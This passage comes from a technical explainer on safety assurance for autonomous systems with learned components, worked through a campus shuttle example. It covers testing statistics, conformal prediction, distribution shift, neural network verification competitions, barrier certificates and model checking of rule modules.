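Wide categories create a different problem, because a detector's performance changes within them. It may find nearly everyone at 20 m and noticeably fewer people at 40 m, so one average for the whole band is too optimistic at the far end. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts confidence intervals around the measured rates and fits a curve to estimate how much the rate varies within a band. The paper tests this on simulated automatic braking with YOLO11, a later detector from the same family as SMIRK's. The resulting safety estimates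 were cautious, as intended, while those from simpler methods were not.

### Why video frames are not independent trials

The rule applies only to independent trials. Successive camera images show the same person in the same light, so misses tend to come in runs. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but these do not count as 30,000 independent trials.

SMIRK's results allow a rough check of whether a detector's misses are independent. Without the cage, the detector missed a person within 80 m in about 0.14% of images. If the misses had been independent, about 3 of the 152,395 five-image sequences would have contained two or more misses. Borg and colleagues counted 201, about 70 times as many.

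The shuttle's engineers should therefore count encounters rather than images. If each person stays in view for five seconds, 30,000 failure-free images come from only 600 encounters. That supports a failure rate below 0.5%, a bound 50 times weaker than the 10⁻⁴ they might have claimed by counting images. Encounters can also resemble one another, since the same student may cross at the same place every morning. Spreading the tests over many people, days and places makes the count more trustworthy.

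The same caution applies to tests of a whole system. Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios out of 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of settings, such as a fast car and a nearby child, occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two, where the person started only 15 to 20 m from the car. It also passed repeats with slightly altered settings. Fifty successes would support a failure-to-brake rate below about 6%, but only if the scenarios were a random sample of real driving.

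### Very low failure rates

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates expected of aircraft software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) restate the argument in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another n without failure is only about 50%. Establishing a critical failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take about 10⁹ hours of testing, which is roughly 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

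The even odds and the 3/n rule fit together. Suppose the engineers start with no view about the failure rate λ and treat every value as equally plausible. After n failure-free encounters, their belief about λ has the density

n · e^(−nλ)

After n failure-free encounters, this puts 95% of the probability on failure rates below 3/n and gives exactly a one-half chance that the next n encounters will also be failure-free. So after 30,000 failure-free encounters, the engineers can be fairly sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁴, but there is still only a 50% chance that the next 30,000 will be failure-free.

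Aircraft software can be certified because its assessors know how developers wrote, reviewed and checked the code, as well as how it performed in tests. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to use this knowledge. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors who are already 95% confident that a system has no faults can expect about 10n more failure-free hours after observing n. In bootstrapping, they require only enough confidence to cover the first year, when few copies are in service, and then use that year's experience to justify the next.

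One shuttle driving nonstop meets 87,600 people in its first year. With the tenfold multiplier, these arguments would require only 8,760 failure-free test encounters, which take about five weeks.

The 95% starting confidence is hard to justify for learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby base it on a near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a large neural network, and they warn that systems with learned components may not qualify. More fundamentally, conventional software can be free of faults, so it makes sense to assign a probability to this. But an image network makes some errors, as any sizeable test will show, so a 95% belief that it makes none is wrong.

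Engineers can still use weaker prior evidence, such as results from an earlier version of the network or from another campus. They then have to justify how much weight they give it, and a sceptical reviewer can always argue that it deserves less.

For a project the size of the shuttle's, direct testing can realistically support a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴. The remaining factor of 1,000 has to come from elsewhere, such as a second sensor that rarely fails at the same time as the first (see the section on runtime guards).

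### Conformal prediction

The zero-failure rule treats each encounter as a pass or a failure. The shuttle's engineers also want to know how large the distance error can get, since the braking calculation depends on it. Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out data into a bound that a new error stays within with a chosen probability. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk introduced the method, and Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain its use in autonomous systems. For the shuttle it works like this:

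1. Collect N calibration encounters that played no part in training. Here N = 999.
2. Give each encounter a score. A sensible one is the largest overestimate of the person's distance from the moment they are 17 m away, in metres. If the network misses the person altogether, the score is infinite.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable error probability δ, say 1%, and compute the position p = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here p = ⌈1,000 × 0.99⌉ = 990.
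5. Take the 990th score as the bound. If it is 1.3 m, the overestimate in a new encounter stays within 1.3 m with a probability of at least 99%.

This follows from the ranks of the scores. If the new encounter is of the same kind as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions in the combined order, so the chance that it is among the lowest 990 is 990 in 1,000. The argument assumes nothing about how the network works or what shape the errors have, which makes the method popular for black-box models. A poor network gets a large bound. If it misses ten of the 999 people, the 990th score is infinite and the bound is useless.

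The argument requires the N + 1 encounters to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent encounters from the same conditions satisfy this requirement. Calibrating in July and driving in November violates it, as does calibrating on single images from a few long videos and then applying the bound to a new person. Having a human drive during calibration is a subtler violation, because the network's errors will later change where the shuttle goes and what it encounters. The section on connecting perception errors to control and rules explains how to bound errors over a whole drive.

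The method also cannot give a finite bound for an error probability below 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of calibration encounters. With 99 encounters and δ = 1%, position p is 99, so the bound is the largest score. With 98 encounters, p is still 99, but there is no 99th score. For an error probability of 10⁻⁷, the engineers need 9,999,999 calibration encounters, or about 114 years of nonstop driving.

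That is a third of the 30 million that the zero-failure rule requires, but the guarantee is weaker because the conformal probability is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new encounters. If the engineers take the largest of 9,999,999 scores as their bound, there is a 37% chance that the true probability of exceeding it is above 10⁻⁷. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 30 million encounters, the same as under the zero-failure rule.

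Coverage is also an average over people. If one person in a hundred on the campus uses a wheelchair, a 99% bound can be valid even if the network's error exceeds it for every wheelchair user. Calibrating each group separately addresses this, but it takes at least 99 encounters per group for a 1% error probability and 9,999 for 10⁻⁴. It also works only for groups that somebody thought of, and the edge-of-picture cases in SMIRK suggest that the important group may be defined by geometry rather than by who the person is.

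### What a proof of local robustness shows

Mathematical proofs do exist for image networks, and people sometimes mistake them for proofs of correct recognition. The most common kind concerns local robustness. For a network f and one particular image x, the claim is:

for every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε, f(x′) = f(x)

Software called a neural network verifier (see the section on verifying a learned controller) can sometimes prove that neither a little sensor noise nor a tiny change made by an attacker will alter the network's answer for a given image. The proof covers every image that such changes could produce, which no amount of testing could do.

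The claim is that the network's answers agree with each other, not that they are correct. If the network misses a person in x, a successful proof shows that it also misses that person in every slightly altered copy. The property also concerns only a single image, and the shuttle's camera will never take exactly that image again.

The set of altered images excludes many changes that occur in practice. Hawkins and colleagues use ε = 0.06 as an example and remark that robustness within this bound is little evidence of how the network will behave in rain. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.06 is a slight change in brightness. A raindrop on the lens, or a person who has moved half a step, changes some pixels from dark to bright, which puts the image outside the set. A larger ε would include such changes, but it would also include images in which the person has faded into the background, where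 the network's answer should change.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend translating ε into something meaningful for the system, such as a steering angle. This is rarely possible for raw images, so testing with realistic disturbances is usually more informative for the camera network. Engineers can blur the images in steps, as dirt on the lens would, and record the level at which the network starts to miss people. This gives evidence about a real condition, but its value depends on how closely the blur matches the effect of real dirt. A robustness proof can still support the narrow claim in the shuttle's safety case that camera noise doesn't change the network's answers on the images checked.

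### When conditions differ from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which engineers trained or tested a model and what it meets in use. Its effect on the failure rate is easy to write down. If a share q of encounters happens in conditions that the tests left out, the real failure rate is

(1 − q) × p + q × r

where p is the rate in tested conditions and r the rate in the others. Suppose tests in dry weather support p = 10⁻⁴, 2% of encounters happen in heavy rain, and the network fails in 1% of those. The rain adds 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the real rate is three times the one in the safety case. For the shuttle's target of 10⁻⁷, rain on that scale would use up the whole budget unless the network failed in fewer than one rainy encounter in 200,000. More dry-weather testing would not help, since it only sharpens p.

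SMIRK is an example of how unevenly a shift can affect performance. All three development figures were adults, and one verification figure was a child. Within 80 m, the system found the child in 99.4% of images. Beyond 80 m, outside the range the requirements cover, it missed the child in 24% of images and the adults in well under 1%. Borg and colleagues attribute this to the few pixels that a distant child occupies. An engineer who varied one condition at a time could have missed the problem, because the system handled a small body or a long distance alone but not both together.

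These figures come from a simulator and an older detector. They illustrate how a shift concentrates errors in particular cases, but they are weak evidence of how large the effect is for a current network on a real road. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators handle sensor noise poorly, such as reflections in lidar data, so a simulated test may miss a shift that would affect real sensors.

The shuttle's engineers can measure the effect on their own network by splitting their data by whole categories, as Borg and colleagues did, instead of at random. They might leave every November recording out of training and compare the error rate on those recordings with the rate on held-out summer ones. A random split would put images from the same wet evening in both training and test data, so the test would underestimate the error rate on the next wet evening.

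Engineers can also gather evidence through what Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment. A proven system, or for the shuttle a human driver, stays in control while the new network runs alongside and engineers record its outputs. This gives them data from real encounters on the campus at no added risk to pedestrians. They still need the reference instrument to tell when the network has missed someone.

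A system can also try to detect a shift while it is running, as SMIRK did with an autoencoder. When Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder whole images, it detected large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not separate cones from people because the background obscured the difference. When they gave it only the area around the detected object, it rejected the cones, but in verification it also rejected many images of the construction worker. The two kinds of shift seem to need different detectors, and engineers have to count each detector's false rejections as missed people.

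Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, compare the assurance of AI-based autonomous systems with that of conventional safety-critical ones. They expect that extending the established methods may partly close the gap, which is probably realistic.

### Recording what the tests did not cover

AMLAS requires a log of the erroneous outputs developers expect from the model, so that the rest of the system can be designed to tolerate them. The shuttle's log should also list the conditions for which there is little evidence, with numbers. Entries might read "wheelchair users: 60 encounters, no failures, supports a failure rate below 5%", "people lying on the road: none tested" and "snow: none tested".

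For each entry, the engineers must decide whether to collect more data, exclude the condition from the operating domain and make sure that the shuttle detects it, or find another component that covers the failure. Snow is easy to exclude because the operator can check the forecast and cancel the service. Excluding people lying on the road is harder because nobody can forecast them, and the camera network that would have to detect them is the component in doubt.

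## Verifying a learned controller

The braking controller takes only two numbers, the estimated distance and the speed, so engineers can try to prove that it meets its requirement for every combination of them, whereas for the camera network they could only count errors. The controller must avoid a region of states, those in which the shuttle is closer than 2 m to the person, and short equations describe how the shuttle moves while it brakes.

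### Bounding what the network can output

Part of the proof concerns the network alone. The shuttle's engineers might want to show that for every estimated distance up to 18.5 m and every speed up to 10 m/s, the network commands braking of at least 5 m/s². Testing a grid of points can't establish this, because the network could command weaker braking between them. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove such a statement for the whole range or find an input that makes it false.

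Most verifiers use bound propagation. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies a simple function, usually the ReLU, max(0, z). Given a range for each input, the verifier computes a range guaranteed to contain the neuron's output. It repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for the braking command.

The ranges tend to come out too wide, because the simplest version treats neurons as if they varied independently. Suppose a value z inside the network runs from −1 to 1, and the braking command is

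6 − max(0, z) − max(0, −z)

Each of the two neurons can reach 1, so the verifier calculates that the command could fall to 4 m/s², and the proof fails. But the neurons can't both be above zero at once, so the true minimum is 5. If the verifier splits the problem at z = 0, one neuron is off in each half, and both halves give a minimum of 5. In this procedure, called branch-and-bound, the verifier bounds the output, splits the problem where the bound is too loose, and repeats.

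A ReLU network has finitely many combinations of neurons that are on and off, so branch-and-bound with exact bounds would eventually answer any verification question about it. But the number of combinations can double with each added neuron, so tighter bounds are very important. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds each ReLU between straight lines, which preserve some of the relationship between neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the verifier also tunes the bounds by gradient ascent and tightens them further using information from each split.

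### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The field's founding case was a neural version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to it, a method that extends the simplex algorithm for linear optimisation to handle ReLUs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

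Ten properties specify what the networks should do. For example, they must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 checks.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 verification problems. α,β-CROWN came first. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant. The networks in these problems ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs. A tool that can load a network may still fail to solve many of the problems about it.

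A network's size also does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but is harder to verify. Most of the competition's control networks are small. Each ACAS Xu network, for example, has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Existing verifiers should comfortably handle a braking controller with two inputs and a few hundred neurons.

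A verifier can have bugs, and a false proof is worse than no proof. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Its SoundnessBench problems use false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof has almost certainly made an error. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after testing only a sample of inputs, and its developer says that such results are unsound. A safety case should therefore name the verifier and its settings, and a second tool with a separate code base should repeat the check.

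### Putting the network in a loop with the physics

The ACAS Xu properties concern single decisions, but a collision results from a sequence of them. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran connected early ACAS Xu networks to an idealised aircraft model and found encounters that ended in a collision. Finding them required analysing the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's position and therefore the network's next input.

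Reachability analysis is the usual method for such a loop. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, define it as follows. From a set X₀ of starting states, a tool computes sets X₁, X₂, …, X_T that contain every state the system can be in at each step, and checks that none of them includes an unsafe state. In symbols, with π the controller and f the plant model, each set must satisfy

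X_{k+1} ⊇ { f(x, π(x)) : x ∈ X_k }

The tool first bounds the network's output over the current set, much as a verifier does, and then applies the equations of motion to the result.

For the shuttle, suppose a person appears 17 to 18 m ahead while it drives at 9.5 to 10 m/s, and leave camera error aside for the moment. The brakes take hold after half a second. At each step the tool proves that the network commands full braking of 5 m/s² everywhere in the current set, and the equations give the next row (rounded):

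| Time | Distance to the person | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 17 to 18 m | 9.5 to 10 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 12 to 13.3 m | 9.5 to 10 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 7.6 to 9.1 m | 7 to 7.5 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 4.5 to 6.3 m | 4.5 to 5 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 2.6 to 4.6 m | 2 to 2.5 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 2 to 4.2 m | 0 |

The shuttle never gets closer than 2 m, so the proof succeeds for every combination of starting distance and speed in the first row.

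The table uses plain ranges, which ignore that a faster shuttle also gets closer. This does no harm here, but over many steps the extra width can accumulate until the set includes unsafe states that the real system would never enter. Geng and colleagues instead use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval that bounds its error. The polynomial can express how the distance depends on the starting speed, so the sets stay tighter.

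The main comparison of such tools is the neural-controller category of the ARCH workshop's yearly competition. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, so they are far smaller than the largest networks in VNN-COMP. The set of solved problems hardly changed from 2025, though one tool became several times faster on some of them.

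The benchmark most like the shuttle is an adaptive cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tools must prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four tools proved this, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

Other benchmarks are much harder. In one, a spacecraft approaches another, and its speed limit depends on the distance between them. Simulations looked stable, but the set of reachable states computed by the tool CORA grew too large to be useful, and no tool proved the property for the full starting set. Tools often limit such growth by splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach split a drone's starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes to prove a property that CORA proved in 33 seconds by a different method.

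Some training methods can make a controller easier to verify. For a robot that must drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. A team that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

The ARCH benchmarks also include VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. An aircraft descends towards another 129 to 133 feet below it and must keep at least 100 feet of vertical separation for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, the networks keep this separation from descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, but not from 25.5 or 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the least helpful acceleration, separation is proved only for 19.5, so the result at 22.5 depends on the pilot as well as the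 networks.

The failure at 28.5 feet per second is weak evidence against the networks, because in the benchmark's equations even the strongest permitted acceleration, applied immediately, leaves less than 100 feet of separation after two seconds. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally when the ten seconds end, so a violation here is not a collision. Engineers who get a counterexample should check whether any controller could have avoided it before retraining the network.

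### Certificates that cover all time

Reachability analysis covers a fixed period, at most 40 seconds in the ARCH benchmarks. A barrier certificate has no such time limit. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions, where f(x, π(x)) is the rate at which the state changes under the controller:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 for every state x in the region considered

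The last condition means that B never increases as the system moves. A system that starts with B at or below zero therefore can't reach a state where B is positive, which rules out every unsafe state.

For the shuttle, let d be the distance to the person, v the speed and u the braking that the network commands. Once the brakes take hold, the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed at rate u. A suitable function is the braking distance at 5 m/s², plus the clearance of 2 m, minus the distance available:

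B(d, v) = v²/10 + 2 − d

The conditions can be checked by hand.

- **Starting states.** The person is at least 17 m away when the network first commands braking, and the shuttle travels 0.5v metres before the brakes respond. So d is at least 17 − 0.5v, and B is at most v²/10 + 0.5v − 15. This is zero at 10 m/s and negative at lower speeds.
- **Unsafe states.** If d is less than 2 m, then 2 − d is positive and so is B.
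- **Change over time.** B changes at the rate (v/5)(−u) + v = v(1 − u/5). While the shuttle moves, this is zero or negative exactly when u ≥ 5.

The safety of the whole braking manoeuvre now depends only on the network commanding at least 5 m/s², which a verifier can check over the input range given earlier. That range extends to 18.5 m instead of 17 m to allow for the camera error (see the section on connecting perception errors to control and rules).

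Requiring full braking over that whole range is simple but harsh, since a shuttle moving at walking pace would brake hard for someone 18 m away. For a smooth function like this one, the last condition is needed only where B = 0, so a gentler controller could also pass, but the proof would be more complicated because it would have to account for the brake delay.

In Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, the car may also accelerate, and the road or the actuators may disturb its motion. The condition is that the car at position p must always keep

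o − p > v² / (2(b − d_max))

where o is the obstacle's position, b the braking strength and d_max the largest disturbance. If a steep hill adds up to 1 m/s² to the shuttle's motion, it needs 12.5 m to brake from 10 m/s instead of 10 m. Fulton and Platzer insist that the analysis include every disturbance in the range, however unlikely, because on a long enough drive an unlikely one may well occur. They use a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, in which a computer checks every step, though people often have to guide the proof.

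The method restricts the learner to actions that satisfy the proved condition. The result therefore covers any policy that training produces, without analysing the policy itself, as long as the equations of motion are accurate. The restriction works only if something enforces it while the system runs, which the section on runtime guards covers.

A Lyapunov certificate proves that a system settles at a target state x*, such as a drone's hovering position. It is a function V with V(x*) = 0 and, everywhere else in some region, V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0. Because V keeps decreasing, a system that starts in a bounded set {x : V(x) ≤ c} inside the region stays in that set and approaches x*. If the set contains no unsafe state, V also proves safety.

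Finding such a function can be harder than checking it. Researchers sometimes train a second network to serve as V and then use a verifier to check the conditions. The proof can use a learned V because it depends only on whether the conditions hold. Kaulen and colleagues include a benchmark of this kind for a simplified drone. The drone's equations of motion are a small network that imitates the physics, so a proof would apply to that network, and to a drone only as far as the two agree.

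### Controllers that learn by trial and error

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, observes the results and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Most of this happens in a simulator, because a real shuttle learning to brake by trial and error could hit people. AMLAS, the University of York's six-stage method for assuring learned components, assumes a fixed collection of labelled data, which reinforcement learning doesn't have. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method into a version called AMLAS-RL.

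The largest change is in the data stage. Instead of datasets, the team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, and the developers don't see the verification plan while they work. AMLAS's data requirements now apply mostly to the simulator, which must reproduce the real dynamics accurately, cover the operating domain, and produce inputs like those the controller will receive in use. The training plan must make the program explore enough states and return to the important ones.

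Under AMLAS-RL, developers should also record the reward function, because a program can earn a high reward in unintended ways. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its load. Verification therefore has to measure safety directly instead of relying on the reward. The log of erroneous behaviour also has to record sequences of states, since a bad action may matter only because of what came before it.

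The example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. The vehicle receives 48 range readings and sets two wheel speeds. The requirements are to reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, to spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and to hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The developers ran 1,000 trials. A separate verification team ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

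| | Required | Developers' trials | Random trials | Trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 in a mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but misses two of the three when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise returning to the data stage. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for both the successes and the failures is weaker than it looks. The 60.2% measured over 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 63%, so it doesn't establish that the rate reaches 60%. The 57.6% measured over 250 trials is compatible with a true rate above 60%, so it doesn't establish a failure. The requirement on unsafe zones applies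 to each mission, and many missions could exceed 20 even though the average is 15.9.

The verification team also built a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle from 5,000 further runs and checked it with PRISM, a tool that calculates the probability of events in such models. The results agreed with the random trials, but both came from the same simulator and share its errors. The published formulas for this check swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results evidently used the intended meaning, but a tool checks only the formula it is given, so someone other than the formula's writer should compare it with the requirement in words.

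The time it takes to collect encounters was one limit on the evidence for the camera network, and simulation removes it. If a simulated encounter lasts five seconds, 500 simulators running at real-time speed would need under four days for the 30 million encounters that the shuttle's 10⁻⁷ target requires. But the resulting failure rate would apply only to the simulated shuttle.

Imrie and colleagues can say that their simulator captures the vehicle perfectly because the vehicle is itself simulated, and they leave a physical robot to future work. The InnoCube satellite's unresponsive reaction wheels are the kind of effect a simulator can omit. The shuttle's engineers should therefore measure real braking on the campus, with a full load, worn brakes and different surfaces, and train and verify the controller over the whole measured range rather than at one typical value.

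### A valid proof on a wet road

Suppose the engineers skip those measurements and prove the controller safe for braking at 5 m/s². On a wet evening the tyres allow only 3 m/s². The shuttle still covers 5 m before the brakes respond, so from 10 m/s it now needs

5 + 10²/(2 × 3) = 21.7 m

to stop. If the person is 17 m away, 12 m remain when braking begins, and the shuttle reaches the person at a speed of

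√(10² − 2 × 3 × 12) = √28 ≈ 5.3 m/s

The network commanded full braking at the right moment, and the proof is correct for a shuttle that brakes at 5 m/s². But with real braking of 3 m/s², the barrier function B changes at the rate v(1 − 3/5) = 0.4v, which is positive, so the last condition fails. Checking the network more thoroughly wouldn't have revealed this, because the false assumption is about the road.

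The engineers could repeat the proof for braking at 3 m/s². The shuttle would then have to start braking when the person's true distance is 23.7 m, and the camera network would have to meet its error bound at that distance. Alternatively, they could lower the speed limit on wet days. At 8.1 m/s the shuttle stops within 15 m even at 3 m/s², so the original distances still work. Either way, the safety case still assumes a minimum braking strength, though a lower one, and ice could reduce braking below it.

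### Differences between the verified and the running controller

Many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules because of this. In earlier years, the judges accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and its output is checked by running the network in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't settle which result is right in exact arithmetic. One tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding in its proofs when it runs on a CPU.

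Rounding matters more if engineers compress the network to fit the shuttle's computer, for example by storing its weights as 8-bit integers. The compressed network is a different function, and a proof about the original doesn't cover it. Suppose its command is sometimes 4.95 m/s² where the original's was 5. The stopping distance grows by 10 cm, and the shuttle stops 1.9 m from the person instead of 2 m. This violates the requirement, because the proof left no margin. The engineers should verify the version that runs on the shuttle, or bound the difference between the two networks and prove that the original meets the requirement with enough margin to cover that difference.

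The timing of the control loop can also change the verification result. In the ARCH competition's Single Pendulum benchmark, a network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the pendulum reaches its target range in time. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum misses the target range. Continuous control can therefore perform worse than control at fixed intervals. The shuttle's proof should use the real update interval, including delays when the computer is busy.

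### Proofs that hold only from certain starting states

Each proof here holds only for a particular set of starting states, which is easy to leave out of a summary. The cruise-control proof covers a following car that starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, with the other car 79 to 100 m ahead. CORA's results mark a controller for balancing a pole on a cart with a tick and an asterisk, because CORA proved the property after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. For the drone, the tool JuliaReach succeeded only after making all six starting ranges 100 times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

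Li and colleagues also found in their survey that safety guarantees often depend on starting conditions, and they ask researchers to state this dependence explicitly. The shuttle's guarantee assumes that it starts at 10 m/s or less, with a person at least 17 m away. If the shuttle rolls downhill at 11 m/s, it needs 17.6 m to stop and hits a person 17 m away at about 2.4 m/s, even on a dry road with perfect brakes. The controller's proof therefore depends on the device that limits the shuttle's speed, and the safety case needs evidence that this device works.

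## Proving a symbolic component and checking its rules against the world

The braking controller's proof needed equations for the shuttle's motion, but most of the rule module's proof needs only the rules and a list of their possible inputs. A tool can often check every combination of those inputs. This proof shows only that the module meets its written requirement. Engineers have to look at the campus itself to judge whether that requirement suits a place full of people.

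### Rules, planners and inference engines

Symbolic components come in several forms. A rule set turns reported facts into commands, such as "if a person is in the path, stop". A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal without breaking constraints. An expert system applies a set of specialist rules to a case, for example to diagnose a fault. A logic solver looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions, or proves that none exist.

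Some symbolic components are ordinary code. In Autoware's crossing module, programmers decided what the vehicle does for each pair of arrival times. Other components draw inferences. *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (Harper, 2000) explains that an expert system usually has an inference engine, which holds general principles of reasoning, and a rule base, which holds knowledge about the subject. The engine selects and combines the rules that apply, so it can reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down.

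Suppose one engineer has written the rule "resume when no person is in the path", and another adds "an object that has not moved for a minute is not a person" to stop the shuttle braking for poles. The engine applies both rules, and the shuttle drives at someone who has stood still in its path for a minute. A reviewer who reads the rules one at a time may well approve both.

The safety case therefore needs evidence that the engine draws only conclusions that follow from the rules, and that it finishes in time. Engineers can gather that evidence once for an engine used with many rule bases. They have to recheck the whole rule base after every change, because a new rule can combine with any of the old ones.

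### Proving a small rule set

The work on a symbolic component has four steps:

1. Formalise the requirement, which means writing it in a logic that a tool can process.
2. Prove that the module meets it.
3. Check the rules for contradictions and gaps.
4. Validate the rules, and the vocabulary they use, against real situations.

Let the shuttle's module have three rules, which it applies ten times a second:

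- If a person is in the path, stop.
- If nobody is in the path and another vehicle is waiting at the crossing, yield.
- If nobody is in the path and no other vehicle is waiting, resume.

Engineers usually write requirements for such a module in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on". The requirement never to command "resume" while the camera network reports a person in the path becomes

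G (person → ¬resume)

A module that never resumes would satisfy this perfectly, so the engineers need a second property:

G (yield → F resume)

Whenever the shuttle yields, it eventually drives on.

A model checker is a program that tests such properties by exploring every state a system can reach. Each shuttle has three possible commands and either a person in its path or nobody, which makes six states. Two shuttles at a crossing have 36 joint states, which the program can explore almost instantly, but ten shuttles have about 60 million. This growth is the main limit of the method. SPIN, a widely used model checker, turns the property into a small machine that accepts only the runs that violate it, then searches for a run that both this machine and the model allow. If SPIN finds such a run, it prints it step by step; otherwise, the property holds for the model.

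The first property passes. The second fails, and the checker might begin by producing a run in which someone stands in front of the shuttle forever. That is no bug, since the shuttle ought to wait, so the engineers add the assumption that the path always clears again, G F ¬person. The next run is a real error:

1. Shuttles A and B reach a crossing at the same moment from different roads.
2. A yields because B is waiting, and B yields because A is waiting.
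3. Nothing has changed, so both yield again, and they go on doing so forever.

A time limit after which a yielding shuttle resumes is an unsafe repair, because both limits expire at the same moment and both shuttles drive into the crossing. The checker finds this fault only if the engineers have also specified that the two must never resume together. A better repair lets the shuttle with the lower fleet number go first, and all three properties then pass.

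Model checking in this basic form needs a finite number of states. Theorem proving, which Fulton and Platzer used for a braking car, has no such limit, so its result can cover every speed or any number of vehicles. But the person guiding the proof usually has to supply its central idea, often an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that every step of the system preserves. For three rules and a few facts, model checking is much less work.

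### Contradictions and gaps

Checking the rules against each other can reveal mistakes that no stated property covers. Suppose the operator adds a fourth rule, "if an ambulance is behind, resume", so that the shuttle clears the road. Suppose also that the camera network may now output "unknown", since Zheng and colleagues advise that perception components should report uncertainty instead of passing on a doubtful fact. A logic solver can then look for combinations of facts that make two rules conflict or that no rule covers.

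| Facts reported | No ambulance | Ambulance behind |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the path | Stop | Conflict: stop and resume |
| Nobody in the path, another vehicle waiting | Yield | Conflict: yield and resume |
| Nobody in the path, no other vehicle waiting | Resume | Resume |
| Unknown whether anyone is in the path | No rule applies | Resume |

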